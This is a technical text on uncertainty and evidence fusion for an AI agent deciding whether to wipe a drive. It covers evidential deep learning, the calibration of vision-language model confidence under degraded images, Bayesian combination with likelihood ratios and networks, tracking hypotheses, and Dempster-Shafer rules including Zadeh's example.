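With two labels, evidence of 8 for "backed up" and 0 against gives a probability of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Evidence of 179 for and 19 against also gives 0.90, but the uncertainty is only 0.01. With no evidence at all, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. A later component would therefore be able to distinguish noise from ignorance after a single run of one network. According to Shen and colleagues, advocates of these methods generally claim that they require little computation, detect unfamiliar inputs well and separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

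The dispute is about the separation. Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink toward zero as training data accumulates. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that the uncertainty learned by evidential methods does not. Shen and colleagues found errors in their proofs but reached the same conclusion by another route. They proved that a wide class of evidential losses trains the network toward a fixed target, whatever the size of the dataset. For the most common losses, the target's parameters are

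α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

where η_k is the true probability of label k and λ is a setting that controls how strongly training favors a flat distribution. With two labels, the total S is then 2 + 1/λ. If the engineer sets λ to 0.1, the trained network's uncertainty on familiar inputs tends toward 0.17, and if λ is 0.01, toward 0.02. A million more screenshots would change neither figure. The original squared-error loss also has a fixed target, though without such a simple formula. In experiments, the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew and accuracy improved.

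*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a negative answer too, from separate theory and experiments.

Shen and colleagues explain the good results on unfamiliar inputs by showing that evidential training closely resembles an existing technique for detecting such inputs. The network learns to produce a large total for familiar images and, in some versions, a small one for unfamiliar images. They suggest training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This did better in their tests, but it requires the extra training that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

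Liu and colleagues give the most developed reply. They interpret the evidence as counts of imaginary observations in a generalized form of Bayesian updating. This gives u a coherent meaning, though not its original one. It now measures "distributional" uncertainty, or uncertainty about the label probabilities for one input once the network's weights are fixed. They show that when S is large, u is proportional to a standard measure of that quantity. But they accept that u doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, and the calculation leaves out uncertainty about the weights themselves.

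*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to clicks on search results and treats it as a useful heuristic that needs extra regularization and early stopping. That seems right for the drive agent too. The agent can treat a high u as a reason to check again if tests show that u rises on strange screenshots, but it should not treat a low u as evidence that the model has seen enough data.

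### Stated confidence in vision-language models

An agent that reads a screen usually relies on a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model can provide two kinds of confidence. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when prompted for one. *Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer, but not every provider exposes these probabilities.

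*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, on 13 visual benchmarks, many of them about geometry and diagrams. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 51.6% of questions correctly, with an average ECE of 0.421. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 61.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.401. Their AUROCs were 0.524 and 0.553, so stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

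Results vary widely between models. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 6.0% for GPT-4o's stated confidence and 37.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Qwen's high figure may be partly due to the scoring, which assigned a confidence of 50 whenever a model gave no usable number. The same Qwen model's token confidence had an ECE of only 4.4%.

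However, token confidence can far exceed accuracy. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed copy of the same model on open-ended questions and found an average token confidence of 0.999 with an accuracy of 55.6%. Dang and colleagues used the probability of a single option letter, whereas Erol averaged over all the tokens of a free-form answer, which, as Erol notes, mixes confidence in the answer with the fluency of the text. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the model, question format and confidence formula used to measure it.

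Training can bring stated confidence much closer to accuracy. Xiao and colleagues rewarded their models for accurate answers and for separate confidence scores on perception and reasoning, and the average expected calibration error fell to 0.098 for the smaller model and 0.071 for the larger. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, then examined what the trained model's confidence depends on. They replaced one part of the smaller model's written response and asked for its confidence again. The confidence stayed almost unchanged in 78–89% of cases when they replaced the answer, up from 58–72% before the training, and in 82–90% when they replaced the image description, up from about 40%.

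The image was still available, so the model may sometimes have been right to ignore a false description. Keeping the same confidence when the answer changes is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question. This is a subtler version of the constant 0.60 in the table.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests frontier models on text-only multiple-choice questions. Brier scores for stated confidence, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to be underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Two models beat the human tester. The visual results above come from small open models and GPT-4o, so they are poor estimates for the best current models, but they do show that an engineer can't assume an answer given with 0.90 confidence has a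 90% chance of being correct. An agent that takes many steps also needs to track its confidence from one step to the next.

### When the inputs change

A model calibrated on one set of inputs may not stay calibrated on the inputs it is later used on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted away from the training distribution. Fog and bad lighting are enough to cause such a shift, and deliberately altered images are a separate threat.

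Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object inside a red box, with four options. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B were:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 (chance) | 0.90 |
| Blank gray image | 0.26 | 0.90 |

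The 0.93 comes from the first 300 photographs. At a visibility of 1.95 m, four of the five models still had an average token confidence of 0.68 to 0.84. The fifth model's token confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it was too low even on clear images. The widely used ImageNet-C robustness test would have missed the problem because its five fog levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m, where the models still did well.

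Giving the models an option to abstain helped. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85–97% of the questions at 7.8 m. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on only 53%. The remaining model chose the longer wording for 96% of clear images, so this option needs testing too.

The same option almost never worked for yes-or-no questions. In thick fog, the confident models answered "no" to nearly everything. The wording of a question therefore affects the drive agent's safety. If the screenshot is unreadable, the model might confidently answer "no" to both "Is drive 7 backed up?" and "Is any process using drive 7?" The first answer blocks the wipe, but the second permits it.

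Low light had a similar effect in a smaller study, Ferdous (2026), *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, which used about 100 food photographs per condition. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 on clear photographs to 0.22 on very dark ones, while its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Token confidence separated right from wrong answers far better under mild damage, with AUROCs above 0.9, but many of those figures rest on only a few errors (about one on clear photographs). In severe darkness the AUROC was 0.62, with a margin of error that included chance.

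Ferdous also showed that a correction fitted on clear photographs can worsen calibration on very dark ones. The fitted temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99. This matched the model's accuracy on clear photographs and cut the ECE there from 0.090 to 0.002. On the very dark photographs, it raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756 because it also increased the model's confidence in wrong answers.

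Asking a model to reason before answering does not reliably improve its calibration. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models on corrupted images, sound or text. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.3% to 23.7% when they answered directly, and step-by-step reasoning increased it for most of them.

Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing the image to the model, instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterward. For a screen-reading agent, that could mean rejecting screenshots that are blank, cropped or half loaded, or that show an unfamiliar version of the console. The engineer can also test the model with blank images. If it still returns a confidence of 0.90, the engineer can learn little from that score about what is on the screen.

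### What one reading should contain

A bare "backed up, 0.90" omits most of what a later component needs to interpret it. A complete reading has five parts, shown here with invented details for drive 7.

| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Every label the model could have chosen, including any "cannot tell" option | Backed up; not backed up; cannot tell |
| Support for each | A number for each alternative and what kind of number it is, plus the raw scores if available, so that someone can recalibrate later | 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03; probabilities after temperature scaling |
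| Source | The model and its version, the prompt, and the screen, log or sensor it read | Screen reader 3.1, prompt 12, management console |
| Time | When the system captured the input, and when the displayed information was last updated | Captured 10:15, console refreshed 10:02 |
| Calibration conditions | Which inputs the engineer checked, how many, when, how many were wrong near the cut-off, and whether the present input resembles them | 400 screenshots of console version 4 from October, 80% of them showing drives with a good backup; 6 errors in 60 readings near 0.90; same console version today |

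The source entry also shows whether two readings came from the same screen and so may share an error. The 80% in the last row matters because a probability of 0.90 already takes into account how common good backups were among the checked drives. For a group where good backups are rarer, the same screenshot should give a lower probability.

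## Combining readings with Bayes' rule

To combine several readings, an agent has to separate the evidence each one adds from the statement's prior probability, which it can do with Bayes' rule.

### The odds form

Let H be a statement and E some evidence about it. Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability after it. The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

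P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The *odds* of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of a reading is how many times more probable the reading is if the statement is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Suppose 60% of the company's drives carry the label "scratch", which gives prior odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A camera photographs the printed labels, and its model outputs "scratch" for 80% of the drives that carry the label and 10% of those that don't, so that output has a likelihood ratio of 8. The inventory database lists "scratch" for 90% of the drives with the label and 30% of the others, a ratio of 3.

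| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | | 1.5 | 0.600 |
| Camera | 8 | 12 | 0.923 |
| Camera and inventory | 3 | 36 | 0.973 |

The second row shows Drive 7's original reading of 0.92 for "scratch". Including the inventory would raise the probability that all three conditions hold from 0.787 to 0.832, again assuming the three facts are independent.

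Each posterior serves as the prior for the next reading, so the agent only has to store the current odds, and the order of the sources makes no difference. Many programs add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, so a source with no information contributes zero.

Multiplying the ratios is valid if the two sources' errors are independent given the true label. Durrant-Whyte points out that useful sources can't be independent outright, since they all depend on the same state. The errors aren't independent if, for example, someone filled in the inventory by reading the same smudged label that the camera photographed.

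### Why components should pass likelihood ratios

Suppose instead that each component applies the prior itself and outputs a posterior probability. The camera component outputs 0.923 (odds of 12) and the inventory component 0.818 (odds of 4.5). Multiplying these odds counts the prior twice and gives 54, or a probability of 0.982, when the correct odds are 36. The estimated chance of error therefore falls from 2.7% to 1.8% with no new evidence.

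The mistake grows with the number of components. Five components with no information about a drive would each output the prior of 0.6, and multiplying their odds would give 1.5⁵ = 7.6, a probability of 0.88. Using five likelihood ratios of 1 would leave the probability at 0.6. Averaging the probabilities avoids this mistake but can understate the combined evidence. The average of 0.923 and 0.818 is 0.87, which is lower than the camera's 0.923 even though the inventory also supports "scratch".

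An engineer can repair a finished probability if its prior is on record. In one of the architectures in Durrant-Whyte's notes, each sensor sends a posterior, and the fusion center divides it by the shared prior before combining. For a perception model, that prior is the mix of cases in its calibration data, which for drive 7's backup reading was 80% good backups, or odds of 4. The reading of 0.90 is odds of 9, so the screenshot itself contributes a likelihood ratio of only 9/4 = 2.25. If drive 7 belongs to a group in which half the drives have good backups, the same screenshot supports a probability of 0.69. (This assumes that drives with and without backups look the same on screen in both groups.)

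With more than two labels, one ratio isn't enough, so a component should pass on the probability of its reading under each label. Durrant-Whyte's example has two sensors and three possibilities: a type 1 target, a type 2 target or no target. The first sensor detects targets well but can't tell the types apart. The second can tell them apart but often misses a target.

| Report | Type 1 | Type 2 | No target |
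|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor: "type 1" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Second sensor: "type 2" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Product, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.154 | 0.692 | 0.154 |

A vote between the two labels would be a tie. The likelihoods favor type 2 because the type reported by the first sensor gives no evidence about the true type.

A military standard for identifying ships and aircraft uses this kind of interface. Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, explains that each source has a table with the probability of every possible report for every class of object. When a report arrives, the system looks up the matching row and passes the whole row on. The fusion step multiplies the rows and applies the prior, which is the expected mix of forces in the area, once at the end. Some older data links exchange only final identifications, and Bodenmüller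 objects that the receiver can't assess what an identification is based on.

The system also warns its operator when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, because the product of their ratios doesn't show the disagreement. Ratios of 20 and 1/20 multiply to 1, which is also the result when neither source provides any evidence about the class.

### Bayesian networks

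A *Bayesian network* is a graph that shows which variables depend directly on others. Each variable is a node, and tables of conditional probabilities describe the links. Using the graph greatly reduces the number of probabilities that have to be measured. With six sources that can each give three reports, a full table needs 729 probabilities for every state of the drive, but 18 are enough if the sources are independent once the state is known.

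A network can also include variables that no sensor observes. The operator's rule requires the label "scratch", but what matters in the end is whether the drive holds only temporary files. Suppose 61% of drives do, and that 95% of those carry the label, along with 5% of the others. The camera and the inventory both report on the label, with a combined likelihood ratio of 24. Their likelihood ratio for the contents is then

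(0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 1) = 10.6

This gives a probability of 0.94 that the drive holds only temporary files, compared with 0.97 that it carries the label. Even a perfect camera couldn't raise the ratio above 0.95/0.05 = 19, or the probability above about 0.97. To raise the probability further, the agent would need evidence about the contents, such as a file listing.

*Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (Pearl, 1982) showed how to do such calculations through local messages when the network is a tree. At the time, most AI systems used improvised rules for uncertainty because many researchers thought proper probability calculations were impractical. In Pearl's scheme, each node sends its parent the likelihoods of the evidence below it, and each parent sends its current probabilities to its children. Only the top node needs a prior. In the drive example, the label's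 prior of 0.6 follows from the 61% and the table.

Passing messages in both directions could count the same evidence more than once. Evidence about the label raises the probability of temporary files, which makes the label more probable, which could raise the probability of temporary files again. Pearl prevents this by having each node divide its own last message out of what its parent sends back. This is the same correction as dividing a posterior by its prior, and it lets each new piece of evidence spread through the tree in a single pass. When two reports share a source, the graph is no longer a tree, and the calculation has to handle their dependence explicitly.

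### Which drive a reading belongs to

So far we have assumed that the camera photographed drive 7, but in a rack of identical drives it might have photographed drive 8. Matching measurements to objects is called *data association*, and the simplest method assigns each measurement to the nearest plausible object. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this is fast and works well in fairly unambiguous scenes, but it commits to one match even when several are plausible. Bodenmüller notes that the association step ends in such a hard decision for many sensors. This is easy to overlook, and a system can lose uncertainty at this step even if it passes likelihoods everywhere else.

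The alternative is to make the match a variable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the photograph shows drive 7 and a 10% chance that it shows a neighbor, which has the same 0.6 prior for "scratch". A photograph of the neighbor would yield the output "scratch" 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1), whatever drive 7's label is. The camera's likelihood ratio for drive 7 becomes

(0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.52) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.52) = 5.4

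The camera alone now gives 0.89 instead of 0.92, which is below the agent's cut-off of 0.90. With the inventory, the probability is 0.96.

Radar trackers combine position measurements in a similar way. In joint probabilistic data association, the tracker weights every nearby measurement by the probability that it came from a given object. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) describes how Bayes' rule supplies these weights, including one for the chance that the sensor missed the object. The tracker then merges the weighted possibilities into a single estimate, with a wider margin of error where they differ.

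### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

Merging can discard useful links between objects. Suppose one photograph shows the label "scratch" and another shows "production", and the agent knows that they show drives 7 and 8 but not which is which. A merged estimate gives each drive a 50% chance of being scratch but no longer records that exactly one of them is. If a later photograph shows drive 8's serial number next to "production", an agent that kept both complete explanations can also infer that drive 7 is scratch.

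Multiple-hypothesis tracking carries competing explanations forward so that later measurements can distinguish between them. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this deferred inference. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong, Mori and Reid, 2019) traces the method's hypothesis-oriented form to naval surveillance in the 1970s. Contacts with ships were too sparse to match by position and speed alone, so it helped to delay matching them until a sensor picked up a distinctive feature.

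The drawback is that the number of possible explanations grows rapidly. Ten independent ambiguities with two answers each produce 1,024 explanations, and real tracking problems are far larger. *GPU-GLMB* (Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues, 2025) tested a tracker on 20 simulated vehicles with five detections each per time step. The method allows any detection to belong to any track or to none, so T tracks and M detections have (T + 1)^M possible assignments. For 20 tracks and 100 detections, that is more than 10¹³⁰ per step. The tracker samples likely assignments, drops any hypothesis with a weight below 0.00001, and then keeps at most the 100 best. On a server GPU, it almost always finished an update within the 0.1 seconds available, and its vehicle count was nearly correct after the first few steps. The test was fairly easy because there were no false detections and every vehicle followed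 the same recorded path.

Trackers also merge similar hypotheses and split the problem into groups of objects that can't be confused with each other. N-scan pruning, a common rule in one family of trackers, keeps only tracks that share a recent ancestor with the best current hypothesis. In effect, the tracker makes each choice final after a delay, often of only a few measurements.

Pruned hypotheses matter more before an irreversible action than they do in tracking. After pruning, the program usually rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which treats every dropped hypothesis as impossible. If the agent has dropped hypotheses with a total probability of 3%, and drive 7 is scratch in all the others, the rescaled probability of "scratch" is 1.00, but without pruning it could be as low as 0.97. Later evidence can't restore a dropped hypothesis, even if it would have favored that hypothesis.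 The pipeline should therefore log how much probability it has pruned and count that amount as possible error.

### Where the priors come from

Philosophers call the oldest objection to Bayesian methods the "problem of the priors" (*Alternatives to Bayesianism*, 2024). A hypothesis often determines how probable a piece of evidence should be, but nothing comparable determines how probable the hypothesis is beforehand. An engineer could set a prior for a drive by counting drives, but the prior may differ depending on whether she counts all the company's drives, those in one rack or those that people have proposed for wiping.

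*Sensitivity analysis* tests whether the choice of prior changes the decision. The camera and the inventory together have a likelihood ratio of 24, so a posterior of 0.90, or odds of 9, requires prior odds of at least 9/24, which is a prior of about 0.27. Two engineers who favor priors of 0.4 and 0.7 would both accept the label at a cut-off of 0.90. A cut-off of 0.99 requires a prior of just over 0.80, so neither engineer would accept it.

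The likelihood ratios need the same test, and they may well be the weaker part. If the camera's 10% rate of false "scratch" outputs comes from two errors in 20 checked drives, one more error would lower its ratio to 5.3, and one fewer would raise it to 16. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, simulated a Bayesian classifier that had to distinguish four targets. The classifier did well when it assumed the distributions that had generated the data, but its performance could fall when it assumed distributions of a different shape.

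### Expressing ignorance

No single probability can represent complete ignorance. *Statistical evidence and belief functions*, a commentary on Glenn Shafer's work, gives the standard example of a coin that nobody has examined. Zero can't represent ignorance about heads, because it means certainty of tails. Bayesians usually treat the possibilities as equally probable, but the probabilities then depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Scratch has a probability of 1/2 if the list is "scratch or not", but 1/3 if it is "scratch, production or archive". Maskell (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, concedes that no prior is uninformative under every description of a problem.

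A better reply is a *hierarchical prior*, which puts a probability distribution on the prior itself. Suppose an engineer is unsure what share of the drives in a new rack are scratch. A rough guess of 0.6 might count as much as five earlier drives, three of them scratch. A well-supported estimate of 0.6 might count as much as 500 earlier drives, 300 of them scratch. If only one of the next five drives is scratch, the rough guess falls to 4/10 = 0.40, but the well-supported estimate falls only to 301/505 = 0.596 because it rests on more evidence.

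The same approach works for doubts about a source. In an example of Maskell's, one classifier gives class A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, but the first classifier's settings are very uncertain, perhaps because it had little training data. Simple multiplication ignores this uncertainty and gives each class a combined probability of 0.5. Averaging over the plausible settings reduces the first classifier's likelihood ratio from about 20 to 1.6 and raises the combined probability of class B to about 0.92. Maskell got a similar result by random sampling. The approach works only if the pipeline passes on the uncertainty about each source's settings, so passing on only the 0.95 is again not enough.

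An agent can also choose to report ignorance. Maskell adds the answer "A or B", which earns a smaller reward than a correct specific answer. With the rewards in one example, "A or B" is the best answer when the probability of A is between 1/3 and 3/4.

### Possibilities missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, so by itself it doesn't help with the rebuilding drive, which is neither idle nor busy. The remedy is to add an "other" hypothesis that spreads its predictions over a wide range of readings. A typical reading then favors a specific hypothesis, while a strange one favors "other".

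In Maskell's example, class A typically produces measurements near 1, class B near 0, and "neither" across a broad range around 0.5. Given a measurement of 2, a system with only the two classes would be almost certain of A, since 2 is even further from B's typical values. If "neither" is included and all three hypotheses start out equally probable, "neither" gets a probability of about 0.94. Someone still has to estimate how widely the unknown cases might spread and how common they are, but a rough estimate is far better than leaving them out, which implicitly gives them zero probability. Maskell notes that once one source gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence from other sources can raise it.

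### Bogler's case against Bayesian identification

A 1987 dispute about identifying aircraft combined these objections. Bogler (1987), in *Shafer-Dempster reasoning with applications to multisensor target identification systems*, accepted that Bayesian methods are optimal when all the sensors report at the same level of detail. But sensors often report at different levels, and one may distinguish only friend from foe while another names a type of aircraft. Bogler recommended Dempster-Shafer theory for such cases.

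Buede (1988), in *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning*, replied to four of Bogler's claims:

- Bayesian methods force all sensors to a common level of detail that is meaningless for some of them.
- Their results can be unstable and unintuitive.
- Their results depend on the order of the evidence.
- A friend-or-foe report can force false conclusions about the specific type of aircraft.

Buede judged all four to be incorrect, and showed that Bogler's own examples of Dempster's rule give the same results as Bayesian probability.

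The claim about order is wrong because multiplication gives the same product in any order. A Bayesian can also handle reports with different levels of detail. Suppose the priors for a drive are 0.6 for scratch, 0.3 for production and 0.1 for archive, and a coarse record says only "not production". If that entry is three times as probable for a scratch or archive drive as for a production drive, the posteriors are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Scratch is still six times as probable as archive, so the coarse record has added no false detail. Bodenmüller's standard uses tables of this kind to translate each source's categories into a common list. Buede and Girardi (1997), in *A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion*, later used both theories to handle reports about an aircraft's type, class and nature.

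Bogler's worry is still partly justified, because the record doesn't distinguish scratch from archive, so the six-to-one split between them comes entirely from the prior. If the engineer had no counts and gave all three purposes equal priors, the same record would give scratch a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.75. Peri describes the alternative, Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns support to a set of possibilities as a whole when the evidence points to the set without favoring any member.

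## Combining readings with Dempster-Shafer belief functions

In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe proposed Dempster-Shafer theory for early expert systems (rule-based advisory programs) because they saw drawbacks in purely probabilistic methods.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A *mass function* m divides one unit of support among sets of possibilities:

m(∅) = 0, Σ_A m(A) = 1

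Here ∅ is the empty set. The mass m(A) is the share of the evidence that places the truth somewhere in the set A without narrowing it further. Mass on the set of all possibilities, usually written Θ, represents ignorance. For the coarse record that contains only "not production", an engineer might put a mass of 0.6 on {scratch, archive} and 0.4 on {scratch, production, archive}.

Two sums summarize the support for a statement A:

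Bel(A) = Σ_{B ⊆ A} m(B)

Pl(A) = Σ_{B ∩ A ≠ ∅} m(B) = 1 − Bel(not A)

The *belief* in a statement is the total support that implies it, and its *plausibility* is the total support that doesn't contradict it. The coarse record gives "not production" a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. It also gives "scratch" a plausibility of 1, but a belief of 0 because none of its mass is on scratch alone. If all the mass lies on single possibilities, belief equals plausibility and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

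To keep the drive example small, let "live" cover every label other than scratch. The two sources have these masses:

| Source | Scratch | Live | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Inventory | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These are new inputs, not conversions of the earlier likelihood ratios. The camera's 0.2 could arise if its model gives a probability of 0.7 that the label reads "scratch", 0.1 that it reads "live" and 0.2 that nobody could read it. An unreadable label is compatible with both answers, so its 0.2 goes to the pair. Dempster's original construction likewise starts with ordinary probabilities for one question and transfers them to a second question, where one answer to the first may be compatible with several answers to the second. Peri describes a military case in which a receiver assigns probabilities to the types of radar it may have detected, and a database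 lists all the aircraft that carry each type.

### Dempster's rule on drive 7

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets that held those masses.

| | Inventory: scratch 0.5 | Inventory: live 0.2 | Inventory: either 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: scratch 0.7 | Scratch 0.35 | Conflict 0.14 | Scratch 0.21 |
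| Camera: live 0.1 | Conflict 0.05 | Live 0.02 | Live 0.03 |
| Camera: either 0.2 | Scratch 0.10 | Live 0.04 | Either 0.06 |

The products for scratch add up to 0.66, those for live to 0.09 and the one for either to 0.06. The remaining 0.19 is the *conflict*, written κ, which is the mass that the sources give to incompatible statements. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − κ:

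m₁₂(A) = [1 / (1 − κ)] × Σ_{B ∩ C = A} m₁(B) × m₂(C)

Dividing by 0.81 gives 0.815 for scratch, 0.111 for live and 0.074 for either. The belief in scratch is therefore 0.815 and its plausibility 0.889, both below the agent's cut-off of 0.90. When a cut-off falls between belief and plausibility, the agent needs a separate decision rule. Smets (1990) presents axioms that justify the combination rule for two distinct pieces of evidence. Like multiplying likelihood ratios, the rule therefore doesn't apply without modification to sources that share an error.

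Both sources favor "scratch" despite their conflict of 0.19. Even two sources with exactly the camera's masses would have a conflict of 0.14, because each assigns some mass to both "scratch" and "live".

The interval from 0.815 to 0.889 also does not bound the share of such drives that are scratch. Suppose the engineer learns that only 20% of the drives in this rack are scratch, and that neither source has taken this into account. Adding this base rate as a third mass function, with 0.2 on scratch and 0.8 on live, brings both belief and plausibility to 0.545, which is below the original interval. The mass on "either" represented only what the two sources left open and did not account for the missing base rate.

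Bayes' rule gives the same 0.545. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, notes that Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of single possibilities, up to a common factor. These plausibilities therefore behave like likelihoods. The camera's plausibilities of 0.9 for scratch and 0.3 for live have a ratio of 3, and the inventory's 0.8 and 0.5 have a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying both ratios by the prior odds of 0.25 gives odds of 1.2, which is a probability of 0.545.

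### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence note, presents a version in which two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to a tumor. A tumor is the only diagnosis that both allow, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is therefore 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives the tumor a mass of 1, which means certainty, even though both doctors think a tumor very unlikely.

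The same arithmetic could lead an agent to wipe the wrong drive. Suppose the camera gives "production" 0.99 and "scratch" 0.01, while the inventory gives "archive" 0.99 and "scratch" 0.01. Each source almost rules out "scratch", but Dempster's rule assigns it a belief of 1, and "scratch" is the label the agent needs to wipe the drive.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the agent uses these numbers as likelihoods and starts with equal priors. Zadeh's example is therefore a poor reason to prefer Bayesian methods, but it shows how much the result depends on the inputs and on how the software handles conflict.

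### Inputs that exclude too much

One reply is that the result comes from the zeros in the example. The camera gives "archive" exactly 0, which is unjustified for any real classifier. If the camera gives production 0.98, archive 0.01 and scratch 0.01, and the inventory gives archive 0.98, production 0.01 and scratch 0.01, the combined mass on scratch falls from 1 to 0.005.

Maskell accepts the strange result as correct for anyone who fully trusts both experts. It seems wrong because we suspect that one of them has made a mistake, so Maskell adds that possibility to the model. An expert who errs provides no information, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each expert erred.

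| Assumed chance that an expert errs | Shared diagnosis | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The shared diagnosis ranks first only if experts err less than about 3 times in 10,000, and few perception models are that reliable. This reply requires someone to estimate the error rate and decide what a faulty source would report. The assumption that errors carry no information fails for a broken camera that always outputs "scratch".

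### Discounting the sources

*Discounting* makes the same allowance within Dempster-Shafer theory. The engineer gives a source a reliability α between 0 and 1, multiplies its masses by α and moves the rest to ignorance:

m^α(A) = α × m(A) for A ≠ Θ

m^α(Θ) = 1 − α + α × m(Θ)

Discounting both sources in the drive version of Zadeh's example with a reliability of 0.99 lowers the mass on scratch from 1 to 0.015 and gives production and archive 0.490 each. Discounting could also explain the camera's masses for drive 7. When α is 0.8, probabilities of 0.875 for scratch and 0.125 for live become masses of 0.7 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the set containing both.

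The engineer can't get α from the source's output and has to estimate it from readings that have been checked for accuracy. A single α also treats the camera as equally reliable in bright light and in the dark. Setting α too low discards good evidence along with bad.

A network might learn the discounts itself, but the one available test gave discouraging results. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, built an image classifier in which three output branches act as sources and a small extra network sets their reliabilities. When Sulc added heavy noise to the input of one branch, the extra network gave that branch the lowest reliability in all three training runs, but the value was still 0.99995. The branches share most of their network, so they may disagree too little to reveal a fault. Sulc suggests testing the method with independent sources.

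### Keeping the conflict

Another group of replies changes what happens to the conflict. Smets's *transferable belief model* leaves it on the empty set, which then stands for the possibility that the truth isn't on the list. Yager's rule moves it to ignorance. Dubois and Prade proposed a rule that avoids conflict altogether by giving each product to the union of the two sets, so that "scratch" from one source and "live" from the other support "either". For drive 7, the rules give:

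| Rule | Scratch | Live | Either | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Yager | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade (union) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0 |

In Zadeh's example, Smets's model puts 0.9999 on the empty set, and Yager's rule puts 0.9999 on ignorance. Either result would alert the agent that it doesn't know what the drive is.

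Converting masses to probabilities for a decision can remove Smets's safeguard. This conversion, called the *pignistic* transformation, splits the mass of each set equally among its members and divides by 1 − κ, so in Zadeh's example the shared possibility becomes certain again. The software therefore has to check the conflict before the conversion. The mass on the empty set can also never shrink as sources are added. Ten distinct sources with the camera's masses, all favoring scratch, would leave 0.65 on the empty set. Conflict would eventually exceed a fixed alarm level even though every source agreed.

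Under Yager's rule, agreement among the same ten sources would raise the belief in scratch only to about 0.86, and adding more sources would not raise it further. Dempster's rule would raise it above 0.9999, which is right only if the sources are distinct.

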